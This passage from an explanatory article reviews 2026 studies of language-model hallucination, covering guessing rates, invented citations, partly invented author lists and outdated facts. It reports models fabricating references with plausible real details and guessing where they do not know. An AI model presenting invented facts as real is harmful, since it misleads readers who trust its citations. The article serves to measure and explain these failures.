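Better reasoning doesn't seem to account for the low hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon and GPT-6 Astra have the same score on the firm's general index of ability, which combines ten tests, including the factual one. On the earlier version of the factual test, Argon got 50% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra got 63% right and had a rate of 51%. So two models of similar overall ability can differ widely in how often they guess. More reasoning didn't improve Astra's score either, which was 44 at the high setting and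 43 at the two settings above that.

Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's low rate to a greater readiness to admit that it doesn't know, but doesn't name a training change that caused this. OpenAI did describe such a change for GPT-5, which was rewarded for admitting failure on impossible tasks. But a model can learn from an error message that a file is missing or a tool is broken, and it gets no such message when it doesn't remember a fact, so what it learned on those tasks may not carry over completely to facts.

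### Have invented references disappeared?

References are a good test of factual checking, because a made-up title can look as convincing as a real one. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

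Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models in this way and classed the one about citations as expired. Some of the problem may remain, because they count a finding as expired once the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. If the effect here is the share of fake citations, a rate as high as 11% would qualify. They also found that hallucinations in specialised subjects had weakened but persisted.

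Models did much worse on a harder test. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked models to supply it without web access. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of their responses. The five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3% of theirs.

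The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model writing a literature review can choose papers it remembers well, but in this test it had to find one that fitted a particular sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, so a suitable real paper may not have existed. The prompt also asked for complete details, which encourages a model to fill every field. The newest model in the test dated from May 2026, so it was older than the two that did well in Queen and Zou's study.

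When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time and the correct year 95.8%, but the correct list of authors only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the right first author and invented the others. This may happen when a model has learned only some of a paper's details. The correct details make the invented ones harder for a reader to suspect.

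Skill at reasoning was a poor predictor of how often a model invented references. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, which belong to the same family as the model whose careful critiques Tan and colleagues used for training, did so in 78.6% and 89.2% of their responses. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 33.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but mainly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. Only one other model declined more than 3% of requests. Topaz and colleagues point out that all of these figures could change if the models could search.

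False statements that were once true are especially hard to catch from memory. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

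Davidson and colleagues' experiments suggest why rechecking might not help here. When they changed the answer in their training text, models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct when asked. The new text hadn't said that the old answer was wrong, and news of a policy change often doesn't either. If a chatbot gives last year's benefit rate and then rechecks it, it could recall the same figure clearly and become more confident in it.
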